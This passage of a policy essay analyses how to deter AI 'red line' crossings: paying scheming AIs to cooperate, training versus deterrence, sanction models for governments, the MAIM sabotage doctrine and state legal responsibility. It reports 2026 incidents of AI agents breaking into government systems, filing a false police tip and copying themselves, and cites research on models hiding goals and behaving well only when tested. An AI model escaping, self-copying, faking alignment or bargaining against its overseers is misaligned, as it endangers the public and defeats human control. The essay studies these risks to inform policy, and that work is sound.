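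It also assumes an AI that pursues a goal strategically, and most of the 2026 incidents did not appear to involve one. For example, the threat of losing property would hardly have stopped Haiku from writing to the police.

Salib and Goldstein have a partial answer to the problem of escape. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky for an AI. So would an emergency system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips, since losing them would probably harm an AI more than it would harm people. Such threats might discourage an attempt to take over the world. They would be less convincing against a system that copied itself onto one rented server, because nobody would cripple chip production in response to that.

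### Paying an AI to cooperate

Other researchers propose offering AI systems deals without waiting for new rights. A payment that stops after a violation works much like a fine, so these deals could deter as well as reward. Redwood Research proposes deals with "early schemers", systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system should expect a more capable successor to replace it, perhaps one with different goals, so it may have no better option than a deal. It would reveal its misalignment, report security holes and stop its sabotage. In return, the company would donate to a foundation that represented the AI's interests, but would hold back most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its word.

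The payment needed to deter an AI from attempting a takeover depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose an AI gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values each additional dollar as much as the last, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be averse to risk, so that each additional dollar matters less to them. In its main example, the AI values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1 however rich the AI becomes. If this AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, an offer of $394, or about ten cents a day spread over time, is enough to deter it.

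The result depends on the AI thinking that payment (51%) is more likely than a successful takeover (50%). If it put its chance of a successful takeover at 52%, no sum would be large enough, because even unlimited wealth is worth only 1 to it. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with AIs that were nearly certain of winning. Training could also make an AI so averse to risk that it would steal a nearly certain $10 instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

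*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* supports such deals but finds further obstacles to them. AI progress might be so fast that companies have little time between building systems they can control without deals and building systems too powerful to accept one. A company also has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future resources. For red lines, the most important obstacle is verification. People can check at once whether an AI has revealed its own misalignment, but they can probably confirm only much later that it refrained from taking over. Staying behind a red line also means refraining from something, so it is among the hardest commitments to secure through a deal.

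The AI would also have reason for doubt, because its developer controls nearly everything it sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to let models trust what companies tell them when an offer is serious. Such a policy would be hard to keep, since many safety tests rely on invented scenarios. Companies can also mislead a model by accident, as Anthropic did about the internet connection in its hacking tests.

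An AI that responds to offers and threats might respond to them from anyone, including criminals and hostile governments. It might also learn to make its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments, which helps parties cooperate, also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

### Why training is not deterrence

Training a model not to copy itself is prevention by design rather than deterrence, even though developers speak of rewarding and penalizing the model. A penalty in training is a calculation that adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to produce a similar output again. The model does not have to know about the penalty or fear it. Deterrence, by contrast, leaves the target's goals alone and threatens consequences for acting on them. Training is more like a device that limits a car's speed than a fine for speeding,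 although it is much less dependable.

Salib and Goldstein make the same distinction when they compare their plan with a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law. Their own plan would add outside pressure by letting courts take money or freedoms from a system that disobeyed. Forethought would combine the two by training an AI to be cautious and then using payments to influence what it does.

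Training and deterrence also fail differently. Training may produce a model that behaves well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, while deterrence fails when the target thinks nobody will catch it. A developer can confuse the two, because a model might behave well during training only to avoid having its goals changed. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid unwanted goals and appeared well behaved only during tests. A developer that saw such a model obey a red line might conclude that training had worked, even though the model would cross the line once it thought nobody was watching.

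A treaty's threats can work only on those who have something to lose and can change what they do, which for now means people and their institutions. Even the proposals for deterring machines depend on people, because legislators would have to grant the rights, judges would have to enforce the penalties, and companies would have to keep their promises. Training depends on people too. A treaty could require developers to train, test and contain their systems properly, and set penalties for companies that did not and for governments that let them ignore the rules. Those penalties would apply to decisions people make before a system crosses a red line, such as whether to check a hacking test for a route to the internet.

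## Can the threat of punishment prevent a crossing that no government chose?

A threat of punishment might make an unintended crossing less likely. A government cannot guarantee that no accidents will happen, but the threat might lead it to work harder to prevent them, for example by inspecting the companies that train advanced AI.

The threat of punishment has a limited effect. It changes a government's behavior most when that government already believes oversight works and would lose a moderate amount in an accident. It helps least with catastrophes, because a government that understands the danger already has enough reason to be careful, and a penalty is unlikely to frighten one that doesn't.

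### What a threat has to promise

Much of the theory of deterrence comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he distinguishes coercion from brute force. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion requires someone who can give way. He remarks that a driver who claims the right of way at an intersection cannot threaten an unmanned vehicle. A government whose AI system has escaped is more like a driver whose brakes have failed, because it understands the threat but cannot stop the system.

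In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Glenn Snyder, the political scientist who distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, tried to combine deterrence and defense in one theory. This matters for accidents because many measures of denial also work as defenses. A secure test network discourages a thief who expects to fail, and it also contains a model that would otherwise leave without anyone instructing it to. Punishment lacks this second use, because if it does not influence a decision beforehand, it can only do harm afterwards.

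To influence a decision, a threat must come with a promise. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot anyway has little reason to stop.

Governments that threaten punishment often neglect to assure the target that it will be spared if it complies. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from 18% to 31%, and argues that missing assurances help explain the failures. Pauly also argues that the steps leaders take to strengthen a threat make their promise of restraint harder to believe.

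Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a similar idea by asking Americans how they would respond to a hypothetical confrontation with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, people found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The public's response to an imagined crisis is only a rough guide to how governments behave in a real one. But if the result holds for governments, the states best able to punish an AI accident would also have the most trouble convincing a rival that it would be spared if it had been careful.

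### Punishing governments that complied

Pauly gives several reasons why a state might punish a target that has given in. The state may have other demands, for example, or its allies may impose penalties of their own. These problems come from the states making the threat, but AI accidents would create a problem even if those states were completely honest.

Suppose Australia had warned the United States early in 2026 that it would impose trade penalties if an American AI system broke into Australian government computers. Washington might have responded with strict rules and regular inspections. An OpenAI agent researching medicine spending could still have entered the Medicare statistics portal in June, and Australia would then have had to punish a government that had done what Australia asked. Australia could honestly have promised only that careful oversight would make punishment less likely.

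Schelling (1980) considers a related case in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A dog that threatens to bite trespassers may also bite people who are not trespassing. If a fiercer dog would bite more of both, the owner should choose the mildest dog that still keeps trespassers out. The AI case differs in that someone really has crossed the line, though by accident, whereas Schelling's dog mistakes an innocent person for a trespasser.

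Australia could avoid the unfairness by excusing all accidents. Governments do excuse some, and Schelling notes that nobody starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over a border. But he also describes governments that test a commitment by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. If the other side objects, they say it was a mistake, and if it doesn't, they go further next time. Excusing every accident would make it easy for governments to pass off deliberate AI break-ins as accidents, particularly since the developer usually holds the records that would show what happened.

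A threat can work even if punishment is sometimes undeserved. Pauly points out that an assurance does not have to be perfect, because a target will accept some risk of undeserved punishment to avoid a worse one. A careful government therefore has a reason to comply if its chance of punishment is clearly lower than a careless government's. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how burdensome it is to be careful.

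### The price of oversight

A simple model shows how the choice works. A government is deciding whether to pay for oversight at a cost of *c*. Oversight would reduce the probability of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. An accident would do the government's own country harm of *h*, and other states would respond with a sanction of *s*, which they would manage to apply with probability *q*. A government that cares only about its expected losses pays for oversight if

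*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*h* + *qs*)

The right-hand side is what oversight saves, which is the fall in risk multiplied by everything the government expects to lose in an accident. In the invented numbers below, oversight costs 2 and the risk without it is 10%.

| Situation | Fall in risk | Own harm | Expected sanction | Saving | Does the government pay 2 for oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% to 4% | 20 | 0 | 1.2 | No |
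| Sanction of 30, applied half the time | 10% to 4% | 20 | 15 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Greater harm to itself, no threat | 10% to 4% | 40 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Same sanction, but the government doubts that oversight works | 10% to 9% | 20 | 15 | 0.35 | No |

In the second row, the threat works even on an accident, which is the best reply to anyone who thinks deterrence is irrelevant to unintended crossings. But a 4% risk remains, and the government has no affordable way to remove it. If 25 governments each ran that risk, on average one of them would have an accident, and the others might punish it even though it had been as careful as they were.

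The threat also makes a difference only in quite a narrow range. With these numbers, it changes the decision of governments that expect to suffer between about 18 and 33 from an accident. Those that expect to suffer more will pay for oversight without any threat, and those that expect to suffer less will not pay even with it.

Loss of control would probably put a government well above that range, since it could harm the country where it began as badly as any other. A government that accepted this would be careful without a foreign threat. The threat is more likely to be needed for the doubtful government in the last row, where the sanction would have to rise from 30 to 360 to make oversight worthwhile. Convincing that government that oversight cuts the risk by six points, not one, would have the same effect without a larger sanction. For the most serious red lines, then, governments might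 achieve more by sharing evidence about the danger than by increasing the penalty.

Competition raises the sanction needed. If oversight also slowed a country's AI companies, bringing its full cost to 10, even a government that believed in oversight would need to face a sanction of about 293. Heavier sanctions also give a government more reason to hide an accident. If doubling the sanction to 60 led to so much concealment that other states could apply it only a quarter of the time, the expected sanction would still be 15.

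The states making the threat must also consider how carrying it out would hurt them. Schelling observes that a promise burdens whoever makes it when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. If a threat always worked, it could be any size, because nobody would have to carry it out. In the model, even a government that buys oversight has a 4% chance of an accident, so the other states will have to apply the sanction 2% of the time. They should therefore choose the smallest sanction that works, which here is just under 27.

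Schelling similarly advises threatening a risk of war rather than certain war when an opponent may be unable to control "his own agents, allies, or commanders", because a moderate threat may still deter whatever the opponent does control. A government that cannot control its own AI system fits this description well.

For the states that make it, the threat lowers the risk of suffering an accident by six percentage points and commits them to punishing in 2% of cases. It is worth making if each punishment harms them less than three times as much as an accident would. Trade penalties might easily meet that condition. A military response probably would not, unless the accident was very serious.

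### Punishing only carelessness

Lawyers and economists have long studied the same choice in ordinary accidents. Under strict liability, a person who causes harm pays for it no matter how careful he was. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has analyzed how the two rules affect behavior, and his work applies to governments with some changes.

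The sanction in the model is a form of strict liability, because careful and careless governments suffer it alike. If other states punished only governments that had not paid for oversight, a careless government would expect to lose 3.5, from a 10% chance of losing 20 in the accident and 15 in the sanction. A careful one would expect to lose only 0.8, from a 4% chance of losing 20 in the accident. Oversight would therefore save a government 2.7, compared with 2.1 under strict liability. The sanction needed to persuade the government to pay for oversight would also be smaller, at just over 16.

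A negligence rule therefore restores Schelling's promise to spare those who comply, and it works with a weaker threat. Its disadvantage is that somebody has to find out how careful the government was, usually after an accident that the government would rather not discuss. If investigators reached the wrong answer a quarter of the time, blaming some careful governments and clearing some careless ones, oversight would save 2.2 and would still be barely worthwhile. If they did no better than chance, it would save 1.65 and the threat would fail.

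Governments would find this standard hard to apply to AI. A court judging a car crash can compare the driver with millions of others, but few governments have experience overseeing advanced AI, and no one has established how much oversight is enough. Investigations would also depend heavily on developers, as the 2026 incidents show. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own break-ins within six weeks, although it had all the records.

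Another weakness of negligence is that it does not discourage people from doing something dangerous if they do it carefully. Economists distinguish the level of care, such as how slowly someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how often he drives. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver is not liable for the accidents he still causes, so he has no reason to consider them when deciding how often to drive. Strict liability gives him a reason because he pays for those accidents too.

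The difference could be large for AI. Suppose a project is worth 10 to the government that allows it, and an accident would do 1,000 of harm, including 20 to that government. Oversight costs 2 and leaves a 4% chance of an accident, so the project's expected cost is 42 and it should not go ahead. Under a negligence rule, a government that provides this oversight expects to pay only 2.8 (2 for the oversight and 4% of its own 20), so it continues. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full 42 and would stop, provided it could pay 1,000.

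A red line that bans an activity outright, such as recursive self-improvement until it is safe, avoids this problem because being careful is no excuse for crossing it. Like any early line, though, it also stops harmless projects.

### When nobody can pay for the harm

Many people who cause accidents cannot pay for the harm. Economists call them "judgment proof", because a court judgment against them achieves little. According to Shavell (2005), a person who can pay for all the harm he might do will take the right amount of care and will take part in a dangerous activity only when the benefits are large enough. A person who owns less than that will do so too often and may take too little care.

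Governments do not go bankrupt in the same way, but other countries can take only so much from them. Suppose the government in the example can lose at most 100 in total from the accident and the sanction together. Even under strict liability, it now expects its project to cost 6, not 42, and goes ahead to gain 10. It still pays for the basic oversight. But it refuses to spend another 5 on a measure that would cut the risk from 4% to 3%, because that would save it at most 1, even though it would save the world as a whole 10.

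No sanction, however large, can now persuade the doubtful government to pay for oversight. It thinks oversight lowers the risk by one percentage point, so with 100 at stake it expects to save at most 1, which is half of what oversight costs.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates people who cannot pay from people who avoid getting caught, whom earlier writers tended to treat as one group. The distinction is useful for red lines because the remedies differ. If states can apply a sanction only half the time, they can double it, at least until governments start hiding more accidents. But raising the sanction has no further effect on a guilty government that has nothing more to lose.

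The limit also complicates the choice between negligence and strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when someone cannot pay in full for the harm he causes, negligence produces more care if care takes effort, but strict liability can produce more if care takes money. Overseeing AI takes both money and time, so negligence may lose the advantage it has in the simple model once the possible harm exceeds what a government can lose.

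Insurance is the usual answer for companies and drivers, but people with little to lose have little reason to buy it. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) describes someone considering $100,000 of liability coverage who would bear only $30,000 of the loss without it. Seven-tenths of his premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear, so he may sensibly buy less coverage or none. A government would have the same reason to stay out of an international fund for AI accidents unless other states made membership a condition of something it wanted, such as access to advanced chips. Insurance can also make people less careful if the insurer cannot monitor them, so such a fund would need inspectors.

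A catastrophe might leave little room for punishment. The country where it began might already have lost most of what others could have taken. The other countries might be badly damaged themselves, and might need that country's engineers to help bring the system under control. Schelling writes that a threat is meant to deter beforehand, not to take revenge afterwards. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out gains the punisher little except a reputation for keeping its word, and a large enough disaster could leave few occasions to use that reputation. A government that expected this would discount the threat from the start.

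States can avoid most of these difficulties by punishing missing oversight directly, before any accident. In the original example, without the limit, inspectors who caught a careless government half the time would need to impose a penalty of only 1.6 to make oversight worthwhile. The sanction after an accident had to be almost 27, because an accident happened only one time in ten, whereas inspectors can find missing oversight whether or not an accident happens. A penalty of 3.6 would persuade even the doubtful government to provide oversight. It could easily bear that penalty, and it would not have to believe in the danger. Careful governments would not be punished unless the inspectors made a mistake.

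This is closer to regulation than to a traditional red line, and it requires governments to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable companies. But it fits the theory better than a threat to punish accidents. The inspected government knows what it must do and can do it, and the other states can credibly promise not to punish it once it complies.

### Using the risk of an accident as a threat

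A government might also risk an accident on purpose. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In an ordinary threat, a government says it will do something terrible if its rival does not give way. In this kind, the terrible thing may happen whether or not the government wants it to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could doubt that an American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited attack in Europe. It could be less sure that a small war there would stay small, and Schelling thought this uncertainty might deter it from attacking.

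He gives the example of an armed hitchhiker who threatens a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and tells the hitchhiker to throw his gun out of the window or they will both die. The driver does not want to crash and might not, but each second at that speed endangers them both.

A government that had fallen behind in AI could try something similar. It might cancel its safety tests, give its most capable systems wide access to the internet, and offer to restore the precautions if its rival shared advanced chips. It would hope to benefit from the rival's fear of an accident without an accident happening.

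Schelling's account suggests several reasons why this would be a poor strategy. The danger has to be visible, and a government cannot make it visible by announcing that the risk has risen from 2% to 7%. The danger also has to be moderate. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. With AI, nobody knows what the equivalent of the dangerous speed is. Finally, the driver can slow down once the gun is gone, but restoring safety tests would do nothing about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

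If the strategy did work, it would work best against governments that took the danger seriously. They would make concessions to a government that took it less seriously, or pretended to, and others would learn that they could gain by being careless. No one would learn much about the risk from a lucky escape, which Schelling compares to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

Deterrence by punishment suits this case better than it suits ordinary accidents, because the government chose the risk and can choose to reduce it. Other states can promise to lift a penalty when the safety tests resume. But it is hard to tell such a government from one that cut its tests to save money or because it thought they were useless. Penalizing any government that has no tests would not require knowing its motive.

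A high enough risk of accident could also lead a rival to act first. Schelling models two armed countries that both prefer peace, which is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and if both attack, each gets 0. Each country also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. When that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. When it passes 50% for either country, the other does better by attacking first, and because both can see this, both attack. A government that thought a rival's AI project was very likely to go wrong might reason the same way and try to stop the project instead of waiting to punish the accident.

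## Does threatening to sabotage AI projects avoid the problem?

Threatening sabotage avoids part of the problem. No government can promise that an AI system in its territory will never escape, but it can cancel a project that other governments consider too dangerous. The threat also comes before any accident, so nobody has to punish a country that was careful but unlucky. But rivals have to recognize the danger early enough to act, and the country they sabotage may think they are only trying to win the AI race.

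### How the threat would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

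Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals have a reason to disable the project whether or not the country can control the AI, because losing control would endanger every country and keeping it may make that country strong enough to dominate the others. They could probably disable it, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centers that are hard to hide. A government that foresees this has less reason to start such a project.

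The sabotage might begin with covert interference in training. If that failed, rivals could turn to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They expect states to threaten each other's AI projects anyway and want those threats to be more predictable. Under their proposal, governments would explain in advance what they would respond to, build data centers away from cities, and eventually let other countries inspect them.

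In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which is recursive self-improvement through fully autonomous AI research and development. The Beijing statement's rule on self-improvement applies to AI systems, but MAIM's rule applies to a government that runs such a project or lets a company run it. That government can understand the threat and stop the project.

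### What sabotage changes

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, so rivals would not have to wait for an accident or judge how careful anyone had been. The threat can work even if the threatened government does not believe its own project is dangerous, as long as it believes that its rivals think so and can wreck the project. This is an advantage over punishing accidents, which does little to influence a government that doubts the danger.

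Unlike a trade penalty, sabotage can also help after the threat has failed, because an attack on a training run might prevent anyone from finishing the system.

However, MAIM gives a government little reason to be careful, because rivals would want to stop its AI project whether or not it was well controlled. Better containment would make them less afraid that the AI might escape but more afraid that the project might succeed. In the terms of accident law, MAIM might reduce the level of activity (how much AI development governments do) without improving the level of care (how safely they do it).

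Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by attaching the threat to especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a determined rival would choose safer ones. But this works only if other states would tolerate a superintelligence that a rival built safely, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

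### Recognizing the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Abecassis thinks the proposal's main flaw is that it lacks a clear red line that other states can monitor. AI will probably take over research gradually, so a government could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

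Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI companies. A company could automate almost all of its research and keep a few engineers to approve the experiments. Its government could then truthfully say that the research was not fully autonomous.

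Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threat. If verbal warnings failed, early sabotage could show a government that it had gone too far.

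This is a good answer when the adversary knows what it is doing. A government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing so and can stay well away from a vague limit, but a government that hosts an AI project may not know how close the project is to the limit. Abecassis points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can become considerably more capable after its main training.

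Using sabotage as a warning also fits badly with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. If a data center fails and nobody admits responsibility, the targeted government does not learn whose line it crossed or what to stop doing, and it may not even realize the failure was deliberate. The risk of losing a project might still discourage a government from starting one.

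### Seeing the danger in time

A rival government knows even less than the host. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a rival could make. The United States might attack a harmless project after seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. Or it might watch chips and data centers closely and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its US competitors. Arnold adds that a government afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

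Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see that a rival has crossed the line before it can credibly threaten to respond, and it cannot see that without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which they consider easy at present because most AI companies have lax security. Espionage would let a state make credible threats without inspections, but only while security stays poor.

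Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to avoid the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe their projects and disrupt them without missiles. But some of the measures that keep spies out, such as checking every connection to the internet, also prevent an AI system from getting out. A government that left its projects open to sabotage because it feared losing control of AI might therefore make it easier for an AI system to escape.

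The faster a recursion proceeds, the less time rivals would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond. Even months might be too little time. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its own agent had entered Australian government systems, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less access to the records than the company itself. Gradual escalation also takes time, because each step is meant to give the other side a chance to back down. If a recursion lasted only weeks, a government might have to begin with an airstrike.

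The time to superintelligence may also be the wrong measure. A system could escape before it became superintelligent, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that a devastating loss of control might come soon after AI research began to run at machine speed. Abecassis calls this the latest possible point to react, and would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Foreign governments could more easily see when such a line was crossed, but they would have to threaten sabotage over activity that looked entirely normal.

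All the known crossings of 2026 involved models from companies where people were still directing research, so a threat to sabotage recursion would not have prevented them. Nobody would bomb a data center because an AI system gave the police a false tip. Sabotage would also do little once a system had copied itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM for loss of control during a recursion, but for "unleashed" AI agents they rely on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands.

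### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, objected in an early critique of MAIM in 2025 that the threat is not credible. Mazarr restates the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that neither would need to hit that many targets, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

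Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects, not end them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

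The threat of a delay may not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so a government may prefer to try. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government and an attempt costs 5. Even if sabotage stops nine attempts out of ten, an attempt is worth 10 on average, twice its cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time before an attempt was worth less than it cost. With a prize as large as world dominance, the required rate would be higher.

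Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined government might continue. They say the threat would still slow its research by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Abecassis concludes that rivals would probably have to threaten broader attacks, including on targets unrelated to AI. That would be deterrence by punishment again, and the punishment could start a war.

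Some sabotage could even make an accident more likely. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or claim to have done so, so that the United States could not trust its own models. That might well discourage the US military from using them. But a company that did not find the code would understand its system less well than it thought, and one that lost months of work might skip safety tests to catch up.

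Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI down, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and they don't cover whether MAIM would prevent a loss of control. A six-month delay would help prevent one mainly if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

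### When prevention looks like an attack

Sabotage sets back a rival's AI project whether the government responsible fears an accident or wants to win the race. If China disabled an American data center and said the model inside was about to escape, China would gain several months, and American officials would have only their main competitor's word for a danger their own engineers might not see.

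Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the government seeking total dominance is the one that upset the balance. Their answer may be fair when a government is seeking dominance, but it is less convincing when a government has merely failed to supervise a company, which is how a loss of control might well begin.

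A government that sabotaged a rival's AI projects could show which danger worried it by what it did with its own. Delaney expects the United States to retaliate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but to be more willing to negotiate if China offered to slow down too. The method of sabotage would also indicate which danger the government feared. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model counts as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would make sense for a government that feared domination, but it would worry one that feared an escape, because the model would then have two places to escape from.

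Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would dare to carry out serious sabotage. In 2018, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might consider American dominance a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran could not threaten a nuclear response. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with the other over activity that seemed harmless. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then it could easily be too late to prevent loss of control.

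The choice could become harder as cyber defenses improve. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are sympathetic to deterrence, but warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Arnold adds that a government expecting an attack might attack first, and Rehman and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that uncertainty and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would still be afraid without the doctrine, but the doctrine would give them a plan for acting on that fear.

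### What governments have done

No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed their country was ahead and would stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is hard to reconcile with leaving American projects open to foreign sabotage.

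Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hardens and disperses its own and prepares society for accidents and misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also emphasizes resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Both plans would make an attack less tempting, but neither gives a government a way to stop a foreign project that is about to get out of control. Mazarr would at least have intelligence agencies watch for the signs.

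*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in US policy. It recommends a strategy to protect American AI, under which the United States would commit to responses such as economic sanctions if another state stole a model or attacked AI infrastructure. If the United States followed this advice, it would be threatening to punish the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

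## Who is legally responsible when nobody intended the crossing?

A state can be legally responsible for an accident, because international law has no general requirement that harm be intended. The conduct must be the state's own, which is fairly easy to show when an AI system escapes from a government laboratory. When the system belongs to a private company, the injured country will usually have to argue that the company's government failed to take reasonable care. If that government did take reasonable care, it would owe nothing, even for a severe accident.

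### Conduct and breach

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts, who write down and develop international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them. Lawyers regard most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as law.

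Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it, as the ban on genocide does. Otherwise, the Commission writes, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention." Damage is not always necessary either. A state that has agreed by treaty to pass a law breaches the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody is harmed.

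In one of the Commission's examples, from 1906, rifle fire from a French warship during target practice fatally wounded an American officer whose ship was entering the Chinese harbor of Chefoo. The United States agreed that the killing was an accident, but said that the French officers should have stopped the firing when the American ship came into range, and it obtained reparation.

The Articles set out when a state is responsible and what follows, but treaties and custom define what states must do. No treaty or customary rule now forbids an AI system from copying itself. An escape would be wrongful only if it broke some other obligation, such as the duty to respect another state's sovereignty.

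A red lines treaty could fill this gap, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. If each government promised to "ensure that no AI system in its territory copies itself", it would have an obligation of result, and a single unauthorized copy would put even a careful government in breach. The government would be responsible even if a private company had built the system, because the government would have broken its own promise. If governments promised only to "take all reasonable measures", they would have an obligation of conduct, and a careful government would not be in breach even if a system copied itself. These two obligations are roughly the international equivalents of strict liability and negligence.

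A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the harm. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations toward the responsible state. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. This restricts deterrence by punishment only partly, because a government can always do unfriendly things that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary cooperation, without proving a breach.

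### Three escapes

Suppose an AI system escapes the computers it was being tested on, copies itself into the network of another country's energy ministry and shuts down some of the machines there. Whether this is an act of the state where the test took place depends on who was running the system.

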